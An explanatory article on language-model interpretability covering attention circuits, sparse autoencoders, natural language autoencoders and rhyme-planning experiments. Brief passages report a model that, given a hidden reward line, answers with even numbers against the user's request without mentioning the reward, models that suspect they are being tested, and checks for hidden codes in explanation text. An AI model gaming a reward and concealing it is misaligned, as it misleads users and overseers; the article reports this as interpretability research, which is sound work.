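# Checking text explanations of a language model's activations against its attention patterns and circuits

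## Activations, attention patterns and circuits

Language models such as Claude and GPT are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text by doing arithmetic on long lists of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent and how the arithmetic turns a prompt into a reply. Some of their tools translate one of these lists into ordinary sentences. Others trace which parts of the network passed information to which, often through attention, the operation that carries information from one word of a text to another. The translated sentences can be fluent but wrong, so researchers have reason to compare them with the traces. The comparison requires some knowledge of how information moves through a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

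### One token's path through the model

A tokenizer first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". This section follows the last token of the prompt, the second "Aunt".

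The model takes a starting vector for "Aunt" from a lookup table, and this vector is the same in every text. At that token's position, it starts the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The state of the stream at one token and one layer is an activation, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

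Each layer updates the activation twice. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with normalization steps left out,

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x_{\le i}), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention block (Attn) can read the activations at position *i* and at all earlier positions. The feedforward block (FFN, which other papers call the MLP) reads only the activation at its own position. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final activation at "Aunt" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities for the next token. The starting vector for "Aunt" contains no information about which aunt the writer means, and only attention can bring that information in from earlier in the prompt.

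### Queries, keys and values

An attention block contains many heads, which run in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. At every position, a head multiplies the activation by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are much shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. To update the second "Aunt", the head computes the dot product of the query at that position with the key at every position it can read from (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the products). A higher dot product gives a higher attention score, and the scores set the proportions in which the head mixes the values.

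*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, puts all of this into one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Long keys tend to give large dot products, which push the softmax function into a range where its gradients are extremely small, and this slows training. The paper gives this as the likely reason for dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

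Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose a head can read from positions A, B and C, whose scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C. These weights are the head's attention pattern for this query. Because they must sum to one, raising one position's score lowers the weights on the others. If the score of C rose from 0 to 2, the weight on A would drop from 0.67 to 0.42 even though nothing at A had changed. Kamath and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because explaining why a head attended to one position may also require explaining why it didn't attend to the others.

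### Weight is not influence

A head multiplies a vector from each position by that position's attention weight, and these vectors differ in length. Suppose the vectors from A, B and C have lengths of 0.1, 1 and 5. After weighting, their lengths are about 0.07, 0.24 and 0.45. C contributes more than six times as much as A, but someone who looked only at the attention pattern would think A was the main source.

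This happens in real models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT, an older model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the marker that separates two paragraphs, but that changing those weights made no difference to the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each weighted vector, which mostly explained why. The vectors at the separator are short, and they tend to be shortest where the weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). A head's weights have to sum to one even when no token has useful information for it, and the separator appears to receive the weight in those cases.

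Common words showed a similar pattern. A word's frequency rank correlated strongly with the length of its vector (0.75) and hardly at all with its attention weight (0.06), so BERT reduces the influence of frequent words through their vectors rather than their attention weights. In the same paper's tests on a German-to-English translation model, the weighted lengths gave more accurate word alignments than the weights did.

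Vector length is a better measure than attention weight, but it only describes what a head adds to the residual stream. Later layers may not use a long vector, or another head may cancel it.

### QK and OV circuits

The formula does two jobs at once, and Elhage and colleagues showed how to pull them apart. The query and key matrices only ever act together, so one can multiply them into a single matrix $W_{QK}$. The value matrix and the output matrix, which converts the mixed values back to the size of the stream, combine in the same way into $W_{OV}$. For a query position *i* and a key position *j*:

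$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,x_j\,W_{OV}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them. Two heads with identical attention patterns can therefore write different information.

Elhage and colleagues found an error in very small models that shows how separate the QK and OV circuits are. Single heads learned to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit takes "keep" together with "in" or "at" as input, while the OV circuit takes "keep" and raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". No part of the head combines all three words, so the head also has to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

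Because of this separation, researchers can run the model once, record its attention patterns, and then treat them as fixed numbers. This makes the movement of information through attention linear and much easier to trace, but the trace leaves out why each head attended where it did. For the Aunt Sally prompt, such a trace ran directly from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". In other words, the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which Kamath and colleagues call "not a useful explanation".

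### Features, circuits and interventions

A better explanation needs names for what the activations contain, but the individual numbers in an activation need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the matrices to match, and the model would behave exactly the same. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that usually have a readable meaning, such as "first name" or "the previous token was Aunt". The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them, plus an error term for whatever the dictionary misses. A person or another model then labels each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

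A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Kamath and colleagues found a two-stage circuit in the Aunt Sally prompt. At the first "Sally", some heads match a first name with the title in front of it, attend to "Aunt", and write into the stream at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads respond to name tokens, particularly names of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally" and copy the name forward. These later heads depend on what the earlier heads wrote, which an attention pattern alone doesn't show.

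In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model and check whether its behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. Here they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from only the QK circuits of the heads involved, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead.

They suspect they had to alter so many heads because, when one head stops attending, a later one compensates. When they froze the patterns of all other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. So if switching off one head changes nothing, that is poor evidence that the head was idle.

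### Four kinds of claim

A text explanation of an activation can contain several kinds of statements, often in one sentence. The examples below are invented and about the second "Aunt".

| Kind of claim | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What information is present at a position | The name "Sally" is present here. |
| Routing | Which earlier position it came from | The name came from the first sentence. |
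| Computation | How the model arrived at it | The model matched this "Aunt" with the earlier one. |
| Belief or intention | What the model takes to be true, or aims at | The model thinks that the writer misses her aunt. |

An attention pattern is direct evidence only about routing, out of everything in the table, and it shows only one step of the route. A head at the second "Aunt" that attends to "Sally" picks up information that earlier heads brought to "Sally" from other positions, so the pattern shows the most recent source but may not show the original one. Patterns are more useful for ruling a route out, since a head can copy almost nothing from a position where both the weight and the vector are small. This rules out only that head, because the same information might have travelled through a different head, or in two hops through a position in between.

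A claim about what an activation contains needs evidence about what is at that position, such as SAE features or the output of an OV circuit. Claims about the model's computation need more evidence than this. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of undated online notes, sensibly lists what a claim about mechanism requires beyond the attention pattern: what vector the head added, whether later components read it, and whether changing it changes the behaviour.

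An explanation can easily get a computation claim wrong even when every content claim around it is right. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found that some heads attend when the stated colour fits the banana, others attend when it clashes, and these heads lead fairly directly to "Yes" or "No". When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of those heads, the answer flipped to "No". They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. A written explanation such as "the model recalls that bananas are yellow and checks the question against this" would have sounded reasonable, and the features for "banana" and "yellow" would have been present to support it.

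Explanations that mention beliefs or intentions are even harder to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train pairs of models, one of which turns an activation into text while the other turns the text back into an activation. Some of the texts describe the model as suspecting that it is being tested. The researchers accept that the model's true belief can't be observed, so they test the texts indirectly. Mentions of the suspicion rise when they make a situation look more like a test and fall when they make it look less like one. This supports a link between the texts and whatever the model represents about being tested, though the researchers warn against treating the frequency of mentions as the strength of a belief. Attention patterns can't settle what the model believes, because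 where a head attends is compatible with many different beliefs or with no belief at all.

### What each method lacks

The model that writes these explanations receives a single activation, without the prompt or the attention patterns. If it writes that a name "came from the first sentence", the statement is based on traces of the first sentence in that activation or is a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their method reads out what an activation encodes at one point, and currently gives no insight into how representations combine across layers or which algorithms the model being explained runs.

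Circuit methods follow connections across positions and layers, but a diagram of connected features, such as an attribution graph, is only as readable as the labels on its features. Labelling a feature from examples is sometimes difficult, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries have gaps that are hard to predict.

This problem is worse for attention heads than for features. In *HeadVis*, a paper on a tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head that helps the model pick the right option in multiple-choice questions. Every example they examined fitted the same loose template, but they could not state what the head does precisely enough to validate it. They write that if they had a text description of the head, they could test it against every example in the dataset and notice the ones that do not fit.

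## A planned rhyme, read from an activation and edited in words

Rhyming couplets are useful for studying whether a language model prepares words in advance, because the first line restricts how the second can end and the model writes several words in between. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found features for "rabbit" at the newline token after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the plan?* that when Lindsey's team suppressed those features, the model ended on other rhymes such as "habit" much more often, and the words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

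Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revisited this couplet with Claude Opus 4.6 and their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces sentences rather than the features Lindsey's method produced. They edited the sentences, converted the edited text into an activation, and checked whether the rhyme changed. If the explanation at the newline mentions "rabbit", that is a content claim. If the model also uses this information when it writes the rhyme, something must carry it from the newline to the end of the second line, which is a routing claim.

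### From an activation to text and back

In an NLA, the activation verbalizer (AV) writes the text and the activation reconstructor (AR) turns it back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, the target model, which stays frozen. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't grade the text against a correct answer. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they instead consider an explanation good if the AR can accurately rebuild the original activation from it.

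To start the round trip for the couplet, researchers run the target model on the first line and copy the activation *h* at the newline, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The AV's fixed prompt contains an instruction to write four or five text snippets describing a vector, and a placeholder token for that vector. The researchers scale *h* to a fixed length and replace the placeholder's embedding with it, so the AV processes the activation as if it were a word.

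The vector's length matters. For open models, a good length was about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer, and the lengths Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used were much greater than that of an ordinary word's starting vector. They suspect that a long vector passes through the AV's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it, but they haven't studied this carefully.

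The AV then writes an explanation *z* by sampling one token at a time, so a second run on the same activation gives a different text. The AR reads *z* inside a short prompt of its own. It has only the target model's layers up to the one that *h* came from, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The training loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, and the researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

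$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation, and all activations are scaled to length one. An AR that always guessed the mean would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give.

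### Training the two halves

Plain copies of the target model are a poor starting point. The AV outputs nonsense because it has never been given an activation from the middle of a network in place of a word's starting vector. For a warm start, the researchers cut passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then fine-tune the AV to produce these summaries from the activations, and the AR to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

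Claude Opus 4.5 sees only the passage, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might represent. The researchers write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness", and they accept that it adds unknown biases. One visible effect is that later explanations keep the summaries' format of short paragraphs with topic headings. The summaries also teach the AV to predict upcoming text, which complicates the rhyme experiment. An AV that picked up "carrot" and "rhyming couplet" from an activation could infer "rabbit" without reading it there, because the AV is a copy of a model that writes this rhyme.

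After the warm start, both halves train together on the same batches. The AR's part is ordinary regression: the sampled texts are its inputs, the original activations are its targets, and each step adjusts its weights to lower the squared error. The AV can't learn in this way, because its output is a series of discrete word choices and no gradient passes through them. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

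$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2.$$

For the open models, the researchers used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several texts for the same activation and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Within each step, the AV treats the AR as a fixed scorer. They also included a logarithm in the reward to limit the effect of very large errors. Informal tests suggest that leaving it out slows training but improves the writing.

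The reward doesn't measure whether an explanation is true or readable. In early runs without the warm start, some AVs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising, so the AR had learned to decode text that people couldn't read. The researchers credit the warm start and a KL divergence penalty with preventing this. Such penalties keep a model's word choices close to a reference model's during reinforcement learning. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased explanations and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

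Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to FVE. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so a good deal of each activation is missing from its explanation. If "rabbit" had not appeared in the explanation of the newline activation, that would have been weak evidence that the activation didn't contain it.

### "Rabbit" at the newline

All five paragraphs of the explanation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later edited mention a rabbit. The explanation describes a short comic poem and gives possible endings such as "For that is the habit of a rabbit". Both "habit" and "rabbit" rhyme with "grab it", and neither word occurs in the first line.

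Other parts of the explanation are wrong. It quotes lines that aren't in the prompt, and it gives "rabbit" as the last word before the newline, where the prompt has "grab it". The researchers advise reading such texts for recurring themes instead of details, and by that standard "rabbit" is well supported. But the misplaced word makes it harder to call this a plan, because the activation may contain "rabbit" without anything to mark it as a word the model has yet to write.

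*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports something similar in the Qwen-3 family of open models. When the 14-billion-parameter version reads "Someone who handles financial records is", a feature for "accountant" becomes active and leads the model to write "an" instead of "a". That feature appears to represent the word "accountant" in general, not specifically as a planned word.

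Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future word isn't enough to show planning. A model that always outputs the same token would pass that test, as would one that counts upward in twos. They require that the representation of the future word cause the model to write it later (forward planning) and shape the text in between so that the word fits (backward planning). Both conditions are causal, so reading an explanation can't establish either.

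### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

To test for a causal effect, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation at the newline. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and left the rest alone. They passed both versions through the AR and subtracted one reconstruction from the other:

$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{orig}})$$

The two texts differ only in the edited words, so errors that the AR makes on both should largely cancel. The researchers then added this direction to the model's activation at the newline, at the layer where they had trained the NLA:

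$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

The number α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at roughly half of the samples. Their appendix gives a looser count, in which fewer than 80% of completions ended in one of these two words. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

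Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit made the model use the inserted word instead of finding another rhyme for the first line. This is decent evidence for forward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, since a change at the newline altered a much later word. The evidence for backward planning is weaker. In the published example, "starving" became "ferocious", but that is only one pair of sentences, and either adjective would suit either animal.

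The experiment also doesn't show whether the AV read "rabbit" from the activation or guessed it from the carrot. Adding a "mouse minus rabbit" direction could push the model toward "mouse" even if the activation had contained nothing about rabbits. The result does show that the AR can turn words into a vector that changes the model's output in the expected direction. The earlier finding of "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is useful evidence that the AV read the word from the activation, although it comes from a different model.

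### Replacing the whole activation

Direct patching is a stricter test. The researchers replaced the activation at the newline with the AR's reconstruction of the edited text, scaled to the original activation's length. This removes all information about the original "rabbit" at that position and layer, except whatever the AR puts back by mistake.

This didn't change Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it consistently led to "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku when the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey's team had located the planning mechanism. The Haiku result is cleaner because a description in words was enough to specify the new rhyme without the original activation.

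Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give three possible reasons for the trouble on Opus 4.6. The plan may matter most at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the AR may rebuild it imperfectly. The success on Haiku fits the layer explanation, though the two models differ in many other ways. Whether the plan is spread over several tokens is partly a question about attention. If heads in the second line can take the rhyme directly from "grab it", overwriting the newline leaves that source intact. Heads in layers below the replacement could also have already copied "rabbit" from the newline.

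### From "reward" to "penalty"

In the first edit, the word "mouse" appeared in both the edited explanation and the output, so the added vector might have promoted "mouse" in any context. A second edit avoids this weakness.

In the second experiment, a user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while the system prompt contains a line of code that gives a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The model always answers with an odd number when that line is absent, but when it is present, the model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activation at the last token of the code, where the explanations strongly featured the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout the explanations, averaged the resulting vectors over five sampled explanations, and added the average at that one token. They repeated the procedure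 ten times with fresh explanations.

The model now gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than a random vector's. Every answer was still a number. This is better evidence than the mouse edit, because "penalty" is not a word that the model could simply repeat. The edit changed a description of the situation, and the answer changed as one would expect if the model used the new description.

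However, the edit may have erased the model's information about the reward instead of installing the idea of a penalty. The model gives odd numbers when it has no information about a reward, so either change would lead to more odd answers. The comparison with a random vector rules out only the possibility that any disturbance at this token would have the same effect. Asking for any whole number could separate the two explanations. The model should still prefer odd numbers if it represents a penalty on even ones, but it should have no such reason to if it has only lost the information about the reward.

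The behaviour is also fragile. It depends on small details of the prompt and on the size of the reward, and it doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. The researchers describe it as a toy setting.

### Asking an activation questions

Other methods besides NLAs can also get text out of an activation. *Patchscopes* (2024) inserted activations into the prompt of a model with no special training, and LatentQA (2024) trained models to answer questions about activations in cases where the researchers already knew the answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this into a general tool. An activation oracle receives one or more activations and a question in plain English, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment.

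The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. At the oracle's first layer, the researchers add the activation *v* to whatever is already at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This is the same operation as the steering step above with α set to 1. The oracle then trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about a model's system prompt, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activation, which requires no human labels.

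Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, each model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, with models fine-tuned on facts about invented people, oracles for three open models recovered only about 14% of the facts. The oracles also tend to answer even without good grounds, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty.

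For the couplet, an oracle would have one advantage over an NLA, since a researcher could ask it directly what the second line will rhyme with. But the question itself would reveal that there is a second line and that it rhymes, and the oracle could guess the rhyme from that. In a shorter account of the same work, Anthropic gives the example of a model that has detected several things about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might make that inference itself. An AV can also make such an inference, but at least no question prompts it to.

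Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned their own AVs into oracles by training them on questions and answers. Rewording a question raised or lowered scores by as much as ten percentage points. The AVs were a better starting point than the plain target model, but models trained only to reproduce the preceding text were often about as good and took less compute to train.

The larger difference for the rhyme experiment is that an oracle has no AR, so it provides no reconstruction score, and researchers can't edit its answer and convert it back into an activation. Chalnev's Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles do include a reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method as NLAs, training a verbalizer and a reconstructor with a supervised warm start and then reinforcement learning for reconstruction under a KL penalty. "Cycle-consistent"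 means that translating an activation into text and back should return something close to the original. The NLA work differs in some implementation details and applies the method to much larger models and to audits. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had also proposed a similar design in 2023, under the name Consistency Lens.

Several people reached the same design, which suggests that it is a natural one, but this doesn't make the explanations more accurate. Both systems reward a text that helps the reconstructor produce the right activation, and a good guess about the prompt can do that as well as an accurate account of what the model has computed.

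### The route from the newline to the rhyme

If "rabbit" is stored at the newline and the model uses it to write the end of the line, some head at a later position has to attend to the newline and copy the information from there.

The model chooses the first word of the second line from the activation at the newline, so an edit there could change that word, and through it the ending, without any head attending to the newline from a later position. This didn't happen in the published example, because "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" and "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse" share their first five words. If the edit caused the difference between them, it must have done so through attention to the newline, either directly from the end of the line or indirectly through the words in between.

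This leads to predictions that researchers could check:

- The heads that matter are in layers above the one where the researchers made the edit, since heads in lower layers have already done their reading.
- At some position in the second line, these heads put weight on the newline, and what they copy from it differs between the "rabbit" run and the "mouse" run.
- If researchers block these heads from attending to the newline, the edit no longer changes the ending.
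- If the plan matters in normal use, the same block makes "rabbit" less likely in a run without any edit.

The last prediction is the most informative. Successful steering already implies that something reads the newline, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the newline in an unsteered run.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no analysis of attention for the couplet. A limited search of preprints found no study that used both text explanations and attention evidence on the same rhyme. Three studies from 2026 examine attention in open models without text explanations, and their results suggest what a test combining the two might find.

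### Rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues steered rhymes in 23 models with a simpler method. They averaged the activations for first lines that end in one sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference between the two averages at a single token. This worked in every model at the last word of the first line. At the newline, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

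The researchers also found heads in Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. One of their couplets begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and the model continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steer at the newline toward words like "rain", the model favours "sun and rain" after "enduring". The score for the first token of "sun and rain" minus the score for the first token of "every trick" was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. They then ran the model without steering and replaced only the outputs of two heads, in layers 30 and 31, with their outputs from the steered run. This raised the difference to 4.61, or 89% of the full effect. In three other couplets, the same two heads accounted for 59%, 66% and 93%.

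Both heads attend only to the newline and the last word of the first line. Their attention pattern stays the same throughout the second line, but they contribute significantly only at a few positions, usually near the end.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the previous step, in which information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the newline. They replaced the activation at one position with an activation from a line that ended in a different word, for example "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controlled the rhyme shifted from the last word to the newline at around layer 30. Replacing the newline activation at layer 33 changed the rhyme 63% of the time, although this estimate is based on five pairs of prompts and has a wide uncertainty range (48 to 78%).

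Five heads carry most of this information to the newline. Ma and Rui found them by ranking heads according to how much weight they put on the last word. The top three had weights of at least 0.95, but changing just those three did almost nothing. Changing the next two as well brought the rate to 46%. When they isolated the path from the last word through these five heads to the newline, the rate reached 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

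Ma and Rui's linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, could also read the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Yet when they replaced the newline activations at all layers at once, the rhyme changed in at most 7% of samples in each of the 13 models other than Gemma-3-27B. These models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. So an accurate text explanation of the newline activations could well say that "the line will end with a word like 'night'", even though the model doesn't use that information from there.

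Hanna and Ameisen found little long-range planning when the Qwen-3 models they studied wrote couplets. The models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones didn't work backward from it to shape the rest of the line.

Even Gemma3 27B doesn't depend on the newline alone for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to it, and the model still rhymed and planned well, as it did when they blocked attention to the last word alone. It failed at the task only when they blocked both. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 63% that Ma and Rui measured, because the interventions differ. Blocking the newline removes one copy of the rhyme but the model can still use the other, whereas replacing the newline's activation supplies a wrong rhyme that competes with the right one. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model uses the newline during normal writing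 or responds to it only when someone has inserted something there.

The same redundancy could explain why patching the newline failed on Claude Opus 4.6, but without attention data from that model this is a guess. Gemma-3-27B would be a practical model for testing it, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on that model too. Researchers could edit the NLA's text at the newline, steer with the result, and block attention to the newline from the second line. They would need to choose the layer carefully, because in Ma and Rui's steering tests the newline controlled the rhyme between about layers 30 and 40, and an NLA trained at a later layer might describe a plan that other heads had already read.

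## An attention head that matches rhymes, explained by pairs of features

Two heads in Gemma2 9B carry a rhyme from the newline to the end of a couplet, but this doesn't explain why they attend to the newline rather than another token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs, which map a model's computation on one prompt, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the graphs didn't explain why heads attend to particular tokens either. Four months later, Kamath and colleagues partly explained this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Luger and colleagues have since used this kind of analysis on a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhyming words.

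### Building an attribution graph

The individual neurons in a model's feedforward blocks (MLPs) are poor units for a readable diagram, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues replaced them with the features of a transcoder. Where a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it imitates a step of the computation. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

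$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature values, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

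When the researchers replaced every MLP in a smaller, 18-layer model with these predictions, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their values on that prompt. The substitute then reproduces the original model's output exactly, and features influence each other linearly until they reach a threshold.

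The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from source to target, including paths through the OV circuits of attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

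### What the frozen patterns leave out

Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing the first letter of each word, but "National" has almost no influence on the output. The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which their graph doesn't represent. If they are right, a word can be important to an answer and still have hardly any edges in the graph.

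Their interventions have the same gap. When they suppress a feature, they keep the attention patterns from the original run, so they can't detect any effect the feature has by changing where a head attends. They considered the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts, including the one about Aunt Sally.

Error nodes are a separate, measurable problem. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a paper on training transcoders, reports a completeness score, the fraction of a graph's influence that passes through features rather than error nodes. But frozen attention patterns don't create error nodes, so a graph could get a high completeness score without explaining why any head attended where it did.

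In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called understanding how attention patterns form the core remaining problem in understanding attention. Many later graphs leave this out. For example, Hanna and Ameisen froze the attention patterns in their 2026 graphs of planning in Qwen-3 models.

### Splitting one score into pairs

An attention score is bilinear in the activations at the query and key positions. If the activation at either position is a sum of several parts, the score is the sum of the scores that each part would produce alone. An SAE provides such a sum at both positions:

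$$x_q = \sum_m a_m f_m + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_n c_n f_n + b + e_k$$

The vectors *f* are the SAE's features, and $a_m$ and $c_n$ are their activations at the query and the key. The bias *b* is a constant vector that the SAE adds everywhere, and $e_q$ and $e_k$ are its error terms. Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

$$\sqrt{d_k}\;\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m c_n \left(f_m W_{QK} f_n^{T}\right) + \sum_m a_m\, f_m W_{QK}\, b^{T} + \sum_n c_n\, b\, W_{QK} f_n^{T} + b\, W_{QK}\, b^{T} + \text{(terms with } e_q \text{ or } e_k).$$

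QK attribution splits an attention score into a sum of terms, each of which pairs a component at the query position with a component at the key position. Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size, with a readable label on each feature. If a model normalizes activations before it computes queries and keys, they first replace the normalization with a linear approximation.

The product in brackets depends only on the model's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar double sum and separates this fixed part from the feature activations, which vary with the prompt. A pair of features with a strong potential interaction may therefore contribute nothing on a given prompt because one of them is inactive.

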